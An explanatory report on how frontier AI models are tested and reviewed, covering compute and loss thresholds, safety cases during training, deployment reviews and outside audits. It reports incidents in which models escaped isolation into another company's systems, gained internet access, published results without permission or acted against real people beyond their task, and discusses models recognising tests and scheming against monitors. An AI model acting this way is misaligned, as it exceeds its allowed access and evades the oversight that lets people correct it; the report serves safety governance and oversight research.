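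Another option is to group combinations that seem alike. With 60 groups of 12 and 250 tests per member, the total falls to 180,000 tests. If a group passes all 3,000 of its tests, the 0.1% bound applies to the group's average failure rate, so one member could still fail 1.2% of the time if the other 11 never failed. To apply the bound to each member, the institute has to assume that the members of a group fail at similar rates.

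Software testers often use a third method, choosing a sample of combinations that includes every pair of options at least once. Here, 40 combinations are enough, because four designs and ten uses make 40 pairs and the testers can arrange the other options to fit. At 3,000 tests each, that is 120,000 in total. The method can miss a fault that needs three conditions at once, such as one that appears only in small state-space models after reinforcement learning.

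Starting with the pairs makes sense because they help check the other assumptions. For example, if state-space models and transformers differ sharply across several uses, they don't belong in the same group. None of these shortcuts is well suited to dangerous abilities, which depend mainly on the model and the tools around it. The institute should therefore test all 72 models for these abilities, using the most dangerous tools that others could plausibly add.

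### Training compute

To decide which models need the most testing, developers and governments would like a measure that works for every design. The simplest is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. For a transformer, a common approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

The largest K2-Horizon model uses about 23 billion parameters per token and was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 2.1 × 10^24 operations. Counting all 375 billion parameters would make this figure 16 times too high. A developer can calculate compute before training starts, and the result doesn't depend on the model's test scores. Partly for these reasons, several laws use 10^26 operations as a threshold.

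Compute is a poor guide to ability when training methods improve quickly. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. According to 机器之心, Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single run. A government that tested only models above 10^26 operations would miss some of the most capable ones.

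backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this bad news for proposed agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. A reply there points out that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, so the largest may have used more. The figure for a single run also leaves out much of the compute that a developer spends on experiments. Large compute is still a good reason to test a model thoroughly, but small compute is not a good reason to skip the tests.

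### Capability indexes

A capability index combines many benchmark scores into one number. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on an index from the research group Epoch AI, explains that it puts models and benchmarks on the same scale. The underlying formula is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The expected score is 50% when *C* equals *D* and 88% when *a*(*C* − *D*) is 2. A program finds the values that best fit all the known scores, so two models can get comparable capability estimates without being tested on the same benchmarks.

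An index can cover any model that can do the benchmarks, whatever its architecture, and its scores include gains from post-training. But it can't cover a protein model, and it underrates a base model that doesn't reliably answer questions. Scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. Scores also depend on the test set-up. 机器之心 notes that in Anthropic's version of the index, Claude models ran in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in public ones.

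Testers can use a general score to predict where problems will appear. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted a model's general score from its release date, then used that score to predict results on software engineering, hacking and AI research tasks. It made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation because better prompts and tools can greatly improve an agent's results.

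Forecasts based on past trends can fail when the type of model changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared several possible trends on four measures of progress. On three of them, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit best. The reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Tests scheduled using the older trend would have come too late. An index that averages several abilities can also stay flat while one dangerous ability improves, so it can't replace direct tests of that ability.

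### Prediction loss

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes to use prediction loss to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and the post includes loss figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on held-out code from the company. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation, which averages the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token:

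loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln P(token | earlier tokens)

GPT-4o's loss was about 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra's was 0.761, so the typical probability of the correct token, e^(−loss), rose from about 40% to 47%.

Loss suits base models well because a developer can calculate it before post-training, without getting the model to answer anything. The same formula works for dense, mixture-of-experts, state-space and hybrid models. Loss also leaves more room for improvement than a benchmark on which the best models already score 98%. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

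Its main weakness is that it leaves out everything that happens afterwards. The table shows figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the index.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3's capability score was 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. If a developer had required extra tests for any model with a loss below 0.89, it would have tested GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

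Loss can also change faster than measured ability. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for the evaluator METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's later work, puts the increase at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Neither Epoch AI's index of ability nor METR's own shows a matching acceleration.

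One possible explanation from METR researchers is that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning. Benchmark scores can rise for that reason while loss hardly changes, and OpenAI's models have differed in how much they relied on each kind of progress. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a simpler explanation for the break, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. Both explanations could be true. For testers, this means that a given fall in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in ability.

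Comparing loss between developers is harder still. The models have to predict the same text, but OpenAI and Anthropic used different datasets, so Anthropic's 0.279 can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.904. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, also differ. Suppose one model's tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and its loss is 0.90 per token, while another's splits the same file into 1,200 tokens and its loss is 0.75. Both losses total 900, so the models predicted the file equally well, even though the second model's loss per token is 17% lower. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for this by dividing both totals by the same number of tokens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

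A developer could also make its loss look worse to avoid extra tests. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text that contains a Z. An auditor would easily notice that trick, but would find it harder to judge a developer that switches to predicting several tokens at once or filling in masked text, since the developer may have good technical reasons. Larsen and colleagues therefore want auditors who can read the training code and data and, if necessary, train the model further to bring out its capabilities. By contrast, customers would notice if a developer lowered its capability score by making the product worse.

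These measures are better used to trigger testing than to justify skipping it. A developer can plan tests from the compute budget, check the loss during pretraining and calculate an index after post-training. An unexpected jump in any of these measures is a reason to test more, even if the others haven't moved, but they don't show which dangers to look for.

### When an older model's tests are enough

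Repeating every test after every small update would be wasteful. A developer can sometimes reuse an older model's results, but only if the two models are similar in whatever produced those results. Memorised addresses come from the training data, so a change of data matters most for them. Recall over long documents depends heavily on architecture, refusals depend heavily on post-training, and a probe depends on the weights themselves.

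A shared architecture or similar post-training is not enough to assume that one model's test results apply to another. The 801 and Qwen3-30B-A3B base models have the same architecture, yet their MMLU-Pro scores were 23 points apart. 机器之心 reports an automated audit of four Claude models post-trained as one batch. Their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan treats these results as preliminary because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being in a test. But going by these scores, a developer that tested only Fable and assumed the same of Haiku would have underestimated Haiku's misaligned behaviour.

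Even a direct successor can behave in ways its testers don't expect. Without its classifiers, GPT-6.2 Astra refused hardly any of SecureBio's DNA-screening requests, though earlier models had refused them all. Reusing the earlier results would have hidden the fault.

Training records can help show that two models are related closely enough for test results to carry over. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) found that when developers choose the training settings by a particular recipe, the loss curves of models of different sizes fall onto a single curve after a simple adjustment. A model that departs from its family's curve is a poor candidate for results carried over from the others. If a model follows the curve, it has probably trained as expected, but its refusals still need testing.

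The developer should also write down what results it expects from the new model, then run a sample of the old tests on it. If the old model failed 60 of 3,000 tests and the new one fails 6 of 300, both rates are 2%, but the 95% confidence interval for the new model runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, so its true failure rate could be twice the old model's. If a doubling would matter in the intended use, 300 tests are too few. The sample should include tests the old model only just passed, since a small difference between the models is most likely to change those results.

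Evidence that a model is dangerous carries over to its successor more safely than evidence that it is not. If an older model could help a beginner make a known weapon, its developer can assume that a stronger successor can too, and keep the safeguards without repeating the whole test. If that assumption is wrong, some of the restrictions will be unnecessary. But if the older model could not help, the developer needs new tests whenever the successor has a lower loss, a higher capability score, new post-training or new tools.

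## Reviews between training, internal use and release

Large developers usually publish a policy on what they will do if tests show that a model has become dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what these policies share, including timetables for testing, conditions for halting development, and internal and external oversight. In a review, the developer applies its policy to one model. One group submits evidence and another decides whether the model may move to the next stage.

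### Thresholds set in advance

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI sets thresholds only for abilities it can measure, and puts serious dangers that lack a good test on a separate list for further research.

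A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly worsens an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a High model might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model might find and exploit unknown flaws in many of the best-defended systems without human help.

OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and must protect the model from theft while developing it. A Critical model needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. The company must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

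OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different departments, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, so the group can't block a model by itself. A committee of the board oversees leadership's decision.

### Why reviews moved earlier in 2026

Under the 2025 framework, a model below Critical faced most of its checks shortly before release. This made sense as long as the main danger came from users. OpenAI had already identified one exception, a model with hacking skills strong enough that it might get around the company's own isolation and monitoring.

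Several incidents in 2026 showed that models could cause harm before release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. When staff began to use it, it took unwanted actions, including publishing results outside the company, that tests before internal deployment had missed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sessions and then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged what they missed to be minor. But the replay was small and covered only kinds of failure that OpenAI had already seen.

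The escape into Hugging Face's systems in July was more serious. The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a review before release would never have covered it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that the models had reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full hacking ability, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Reducing safeguards gives better evidence about a model's abilities but makes the test more dangerous.

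On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons to slow down: this incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for deployment and put its largest planned training run on hold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the first OpenAI had given to any model.

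Government testers had a similar problem. In August, the AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By October 1, when it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it was able to resume most of its evaluation work.

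On September 16, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a process for staff to report safety problems. Four days later, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added further barriers.

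In that last incident, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job kept running for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that now stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. This speed helps only if someone decides quickly, so OpenAI also stops a research job automatically if monitoring shows that a model has reached the internet.

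### A safety case for continuing to train

On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI published guidelines for reviewing a model while it is still in training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's goal is for this documentation to amount to a safety case, like those used in aviation or nuclear power, but it accepts that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous.

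*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, sets out what the case should contain. The first part covers how training shapes the model's behaviour. The team has to check its data and scoring programs, repair tasks where the model can score highly by cheating, and track whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The second part covers isolation, which the team should keep attacking to find weak points. The third covers monitoring, with a time limit for responding to each priority alert.

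Another member of the team then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently assessing the risk. The training team must respond to it. The case goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. This gives safety staff more power than they had under the 2025 framework, which let leadership reject the advisory group's recommendation.

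Approval can also lapse during the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the affected training should pause automatically. If someone discovers a flaw that undermines the safety case, such as a new security hole, the company should be ready to pause every run that relies on that safety case. After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause with controlled experiments, and the company publishes its findings and informs affected outsiders as soon as possible. 杨 (2026) adds in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model's output. If the model wrote training data for its successor, stopping the model wouldn't remove its influence on the successor.

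The time limit on alerts could burden staff and interrupt training. Suppose agents complete a million training sessions a day and the monitor wrongly raises a priority alert in one session out of 10,000. Staff would have to handle 100 false alarms a day, or one every 14 minutes, and failing to answer even one in time would pause training. A company under pressure might make its monitor less sensitive. Reviewers therefore need to see how many real problems the monitor misses as well as how quickly people answer its alerts.

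The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), republished from The New York Times, describes such pressure at OpenAI. It reports that two employees warned executives about security months before the models escaped, and that executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. A compulsory dissent report would at least have required a written answer to the employees' warnings. The guidelines also tie senior leaders' performance reviews partly to the safety case and to how they respond to incidents, which gives them a reason to take objections seriously. But OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

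Some researchers doubt that safety cases can work for advanced AI. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) explains that safety engineers first draw a boundary around the system they are responsible for, then argue that the system is acceptably safe under particular conditions, usually when people use it as intended. Long, a doctoral student who works among safety engineers at the University of York, thinks it is unclear how to do this for highly capable AI without first solving hard scientific problems. One difficulty is that models can cross the boundary their engineers have drawn, as OpenAI's models did in the Hugging Face incident.

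It is still easier to make a safety case for a training run than for the release of a base model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context. The developer controls the whole context of a training run, which is a particular computing cluster with known tasks and tools, but the context of a released base model is whatever its users build. However, the developer doesn't know exactly what the model will be able to do by the end of training, so a safety case written at the start needs updating as new checkpoints come in.

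OpenAI's guidelines concern reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and receives scores. A newly pretrained base model would first undergo this kind of review when its developer wanted to train it further with reinforcement learning.

### From research to staff use and public release

On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended this approach to the whole life of a model. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞 describes four kinds of protection: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring what it does. OpenAI expects any one of them to fail at some point, so it uses them together and changes which ones it emphasizes at each stage.

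During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't think training can yet make a model reliably safe. It trains frontier models without a live internet connection and has its strongest models try to escape the isolation. Research can be riskier than ordinary use because the models haven't finished their safety training, they take huge numbers of actions that nobody checks individually, and researchers sometimes run them on a much larger scale than customers do. For example, OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

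Internal deployment takes the model out of isolation. Staff may then use it with the internet and with OpenAI's Slack messages and source code, so it could leak secrets or damage the systems that the company uses to build other models. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model evades restrictions and how easy it is to monitor. Some tests replay records of work that staff did with Codex, the company's coding agent. These tests resemble real use more closely than invented tasks would, but old records can't include tasks that only a stronger model could attempt.

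OpenAI also applies its public products' filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it monitors all staff use of frontier models. It uses what it learns at this stage when deciding on public release. For example, reviewers re-examine alerts from internal use to see whether the model's behaviour has changed.

Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests of the model's behaviour and safeguards, and outside organisations test the most capable models. OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could foreseeably make that judgment wrong. This record is particularly useful for models derived from a base model, because a new tool or a better way to draw out abilities can invalidate an earlier decision.

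| Review | Evidence | Who decides | What blocks progress | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Continuing a training run** | Safety case and dissent report | Senior research and safety leaders | One veto, a missed alert or a flaw in the case | Pause affected runs, find the cause and publish it |
| **Use by staff** | Tests of behaviour and of how easy the model is to monitor | Leadership, with possible review by the Safety Advisory Group | Evidence below the required standard | Suspend access, write new tests and restore access gradually |
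| **Public release** | Tests of abilities and safeguards, some by outsiders | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Too much remaining risk | Add safeguards or cancel the release |

These reviews can lead a company to cancel a release. In late September, the Otago Daily Times reported that OpenAI had done so (*OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*). But a model that reaches the highest threshold can still be released. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical and then released it with stronger safeguards, as its framework allows. The thresholds determine which safeguards a model needs, and the company still has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

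### Testing several snapshots

A review of only the finished model comes too late to affect its training and may miss abilities that an earlier version showed more clearly. Some developers therefore test several snapshots (checkpoints chosen for evaluation). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, Anthropic tested six: an early snapshot with minimal fine-tuning, two helpful-only versions, two candidates for release and the final model. Different snapshots did best in different fields, so Anthropic used the highest score on each test for its main results.

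Taking the highest score makes a model look slightly more capable than it is, as does picking the best of several question formats. Overestimating is usually the safer mistake in a test for dangerous abilities. Taking the highest score would be the wrong method for testing safeguards, because the lowest score matters more there.

OpenAI has also given outsiders access to snapshots. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes the company's account of testing GPT-4o before release. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked for several months with snapshots from different stages of training and with safeguards at different stages of completion. This gave OpenAI time to act on their findings. However, the final model may lack faults found in an early snapshot and may have new ones, so it needs its own tests even if the snapshots were tested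 thoroughly.

Google DeepMind organises its reviews around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without further safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It sets lower alert thresholds so that tests give a warning before a model reaches one of these levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company reviews a safety case before the external launch of a model that has reached a relevant level. It extended this review to large-scale internal deployment for models that could greatly speed up AI research. This moved one kind of review ahead of release, but internal use still comes later than the point at which OpenAI's research models escaped. Anthropic's snapshots and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds both give earlier warning than a single final test, and a developer could easily use them together.

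### What the AI Security Institute wants during development

The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) argues that rapid progress has outpaced several practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their models. It calls for new technical practices and controls because risks now emerge during development. The institute wants to work these out with developers and others. It expects them to inform formal standards later but is not trying to make them compulsory.

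The institute promised such controls after its August incident. It said it would not resume its highest-risk tests until it had tightened control of internet access, set up monitoring during tests, and reviewed the design of the tests and their environments.

The institute gave its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Testing without that access is safer, but it may underestimate what an attacker could do with the model. Testers can build imitation websites and networks, but the model may then recognise that it is being tested. For the most dangerous abilities, some loss of realism is probably worth accepting, as long as testers allow for it when they interpret a low score.

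### Matching the checks to the model and its release

A full set of reviews would be excessive for a small model that only sorts invoices. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil-society groups, made an early attempt to match the checks to the model and its release in its October 2023 *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. A developer chose one of three capability levels, from specialised to frontier, and one of four forms of release, such as open access or access through an interface. The guidance listed the recommended practices for each combination. For frontier models, it recommended starting with staged releases and restricted access.

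Later policies rely more on tests of specific abilities. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable. It starts with cheap preliminary tests, a threshold for general capability, and "pre-hazard" thresholds that come before the ones for hazardous abilities. This saves a small developer from running expensive biology or hacking trials on a model that is clearly too weak to need them. A model with a low general score may still be unusually good at one dangerous task, so the cheap tests should cover each danger separately.

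Forms of release have also become more varied. OpenAI now adjusts its safeguards to both what a model can do and how it plans to distribute it. It offers stronger abilities to vetted users through Daybreak, a programme for cyber defenders, and Rosalind, a model for life scientists. The company can therefore refuse a request from the public that it would accept from a known laboratory. The review must also cover the vetting process, because an impostor or someone using a stolen account would get the less restricted service.

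### Open weights

Since a company can't withdraw published weights, the last review before publication has to treat every safeguard in the model as removable. It also has to cover any base model or earlier checkpoints the company plans to publish.

A developer can still release the model in stages, offering it through an interface first, fixing the faults that users find, and publishing the weights later. This works well for finding ordinary faults and weak safeguards. It reveals less about deliberate misuse, because an attacker may wait for the weights and then work in private.

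Open models also affect how long a closed model's safeguards remain useful. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays at four to seven months, open models could match a closed model released in September 2026 between January and April 2027. A closed developer's restrictions still give defenders time to repair their systems, but a reviewer shouldn't count on them for years. The existence of closed models with similar abilities is a weak argument for releasing an open one, because closed developers can block or monitor users.

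### Companies that set their own thresholds

The main criticism of these reviews is that the same company sets the threshold, runs the tests, judges the result and can rewrite the rules. It also loses money if it delays a model. OpenAI's rules required it to halt development of a model rated Critical only until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides what is adequate. Even a sincere reviewer may find it hard to block a model that hundreds of colleagues have spent months building.

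Companies revise their rules, sometimes often. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework", and three new versions took effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026. In 2025, OpenAI split its old category of model autonomy into three and kept thresholds only for self-improvement. It moved long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, to its research list because it thought the threat was not yet understood well enough. A year later, its models got into another company's systems without anyone directing them to. Formal thresholds for autonomy might not have prevented that, but the revision had left OpenAI with fewer fixed requirements for this ability.

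The companies reply that fixed rules would soon be out of date, and OpenAI expects its training guidelines to change as it learns more. The 2026 incidents support this argument, since rules written mainly for public release didn't suit models in training. Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison with each new version so outsiders can see the changes. It also has a policy that protects staff who report breaches. OpenAI wants governments to set safety and security requirements and get better at testing models before deployment.

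This is a good argument for revising the rules, but not for letting a company do so while it decides on a particular model. Developers could remove much of that conflict by applying any looser threshold only to models they have not begun to test. Support for future laws doesn't solve the problem for models already in training. Until a law or an outside auditor can hold a company to its earlier commitments, the strength of a review depends largely on whether the people with a veto are willing to use it.

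## What outside auditors examine and how much access they need

If a company can loosen its own rules, outsiders need another way to find out whether its models are safe. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed an audit by a separate team inside the company, because insiders can see the data and design decisions before release. The team defines the audit's scope, maps the people and processes involved, collects documents, tests the system and then considers whether the company should go ahead. This works less well for a base model because the audit's scope depends on an intended use.

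*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) divides auditing into three layers. A governance audit examines the developer, a model audit examines the model after pretraining but before release, and an application audit examines a product built on the model. A governance audit might find that nobody at the developer has the power to stop a release, and a model audit might find memorised addresses or stereotypes. If an employer uses the model to score job interviews, only an application audit could find that the tool unfairly rejects one group of applicants for a particular job.

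### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They warn against judging overall risk from tests of one part. A model may pass every test and still cause harm if someone steals its weights or the developer's staff use it without monitoring. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the Hugging Face incident to make a similar case. No test of a final checkpoint could have prevented that incident.

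Not every audit can support the same confidence, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Access and evidence | Confidence it supports | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Some private information, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best existing practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
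| **AAL-2** | More private information and less reliance on the company's statements | Conclusions about risks across the company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| **AAL-3** | Broader access, with fewer of the company's assumptions taken on trust | More than AAL-2, but serious deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| **AAL-4** | Enough independent evidence to detect serious deception | The company has not deceived the auditors about anything material | Not yet feasible |

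At the two audit levels now feasible, a company determined to hide a dangerous checkpoint might succeed. An AAL-2 audit is still useful because many failures come from mistakes the company hasn't noticed.

The levels don't translate into fixed durations. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of things that change slowly (such as governance), continuous automated checks of things that change quickly, and extra reviews after a major release or incident. Each finding should state its assumptions and lapse when they no longer hold. For example, a finding that a base model is safe for staff to use while it has no internet access should lapse once the developer connects it to the internet.

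### What each kind of access lets an auditor check

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access covers all of the model's internal activity and allows fine-tuning. Evaluators may also get information about how the developer trained and tested the model.

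| Access | What an auditor can check | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Outputs** | Whether the model shows an ability and whether its safeguards block requests | A weak prompt hides an ability |
| **Token probabilities** | Knowledge that a base model doesn't express in a reply | Knowledge may not lead to successful action |
| **Fine-tuning** | What a little more training adds, and whether removed knowledge returns | The auditor has too little time, data or computing power |
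| **Internal activity** | Signs that the model recognises a test or is hiding something | A probe detects information that the model doesn't use |
| **Training information** | Leaked test questions, planted text and rewards for cheating | The records are incomplete |
| **Staff** | Who makes decisions and what happens after an alert | People don't know or don't say |

Black-box access is much less useful for testing a base model than for testing a finished assistant, because auditors need grey-box access to compare the probabilities of whole answers and white-box access to do light fine-tuning. An auditor with only black-box access can therefore find some of what a base model can do, but has little basis for saying that it lacks a particular ability.

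Evaluators can do this work without a copy of the weights, because the developer can run their fine-tuning jobs or measurements on its own machines and return the results. This arrangement can still leak secrets, because people can use token probabilities to infer a model's size and parts of its architecture. Charnock and colleagues think developers can keep these risks manageable with restricted accounts, activity logs and legal agreements.

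Access to models' internal activity is becoming more important as models get better at recognising tests. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be able to steer models, which means altering their internal activity while they run. If an evaluator suppresses the signs that a model recognises a test and the model then behaves worse, its original good behaviour was weak evidence that it would behave well outside tests. Apollo Research says that alignment tests of Claude Mythos Preview used steering.

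Auditors also can't learn much from finished weights about how a model came to behave as it does. Apollo Research therefore proposes *training-run assessments*, in which outsiders examine post-training through intermediate checkpoints, fine-tuning data, reward signals and records of what the model did. They would also check how the developer responded to warning signs. For a base model, an auditor would need the equivalent records from pretraining, including those that show the stages of data processing and the points where engineers rolled the run back.

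Time limits what evaluators can do with any of this access. Charnock and colleagues describe arrangements that range from no access before release to more than 20 working days. In 2025, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week may be enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to investigate failures or design better tests. Longer access takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release.

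METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten working days before its release. METR ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. This is useful expert review, but an error in Anthropic's figures could have carried over into METR's conclusion.

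Charnock and colleagues suggest matching access to how much a model has changed. Black-box access and minimal information may be enough for a minor update, while a significant increase in ability needs grey-box access and substantial information. They reserve white-box access and comprehensive information for cases such as a step change in ability or a release decision that depends on the results. But someone has to judge the size of the increase before the evaluators have tested the model. A developer could make a first estimate from prediction loss or a capability index.

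### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, several proposals went beyond access to a model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research organisation GovAI, proposes that independent evaluators work in developers' offices with access similar to employees'. Inspectors already work on site in banks, nuclear plants and meat factories.

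They recommend starting with three areas:

- **Monitoring of internal agents.** Evaluators check whether monitors cover the important activity, whether they catch harmful behaviour, and whether people deal with the alerts properly.
- **Security controls and permissions.** Evaluators examine the limits on what internal agents can do and try to get around them.
- **Alignment.** Evaluators look for deception, cheating on tasks and similar behaviour throughout a model's life, and judge whether current training methods will still work on stronger models.

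Evaluators would have the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. If the company refused a request for more access, it would have to give a reason. Evaluators would work continuously and carry out extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes.

At least once a quarter, the evaluators would publish a detailed report with their evidence, uncertainties and any recommendations the company had not yet acted on. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked, and the evaluators would tell readers if a redaction affected their conclusions. A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, and the company would publish its plans for acting on the recommendations. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body, then to a government agency if nothing else worked.

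Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead starts from the developer's safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or disprove. It focuses on scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer in pursuit of unintended goals. If a developer claimed that its monitor catches attempts to sabotage training, for example, evaluators could stage such attempts and count how many the monitor missed. Testing claims makes failure easier to recognise, but evaluators who check only those claims may miss problems the developer has never mentioned, which GovAI's broader access is better for finding.

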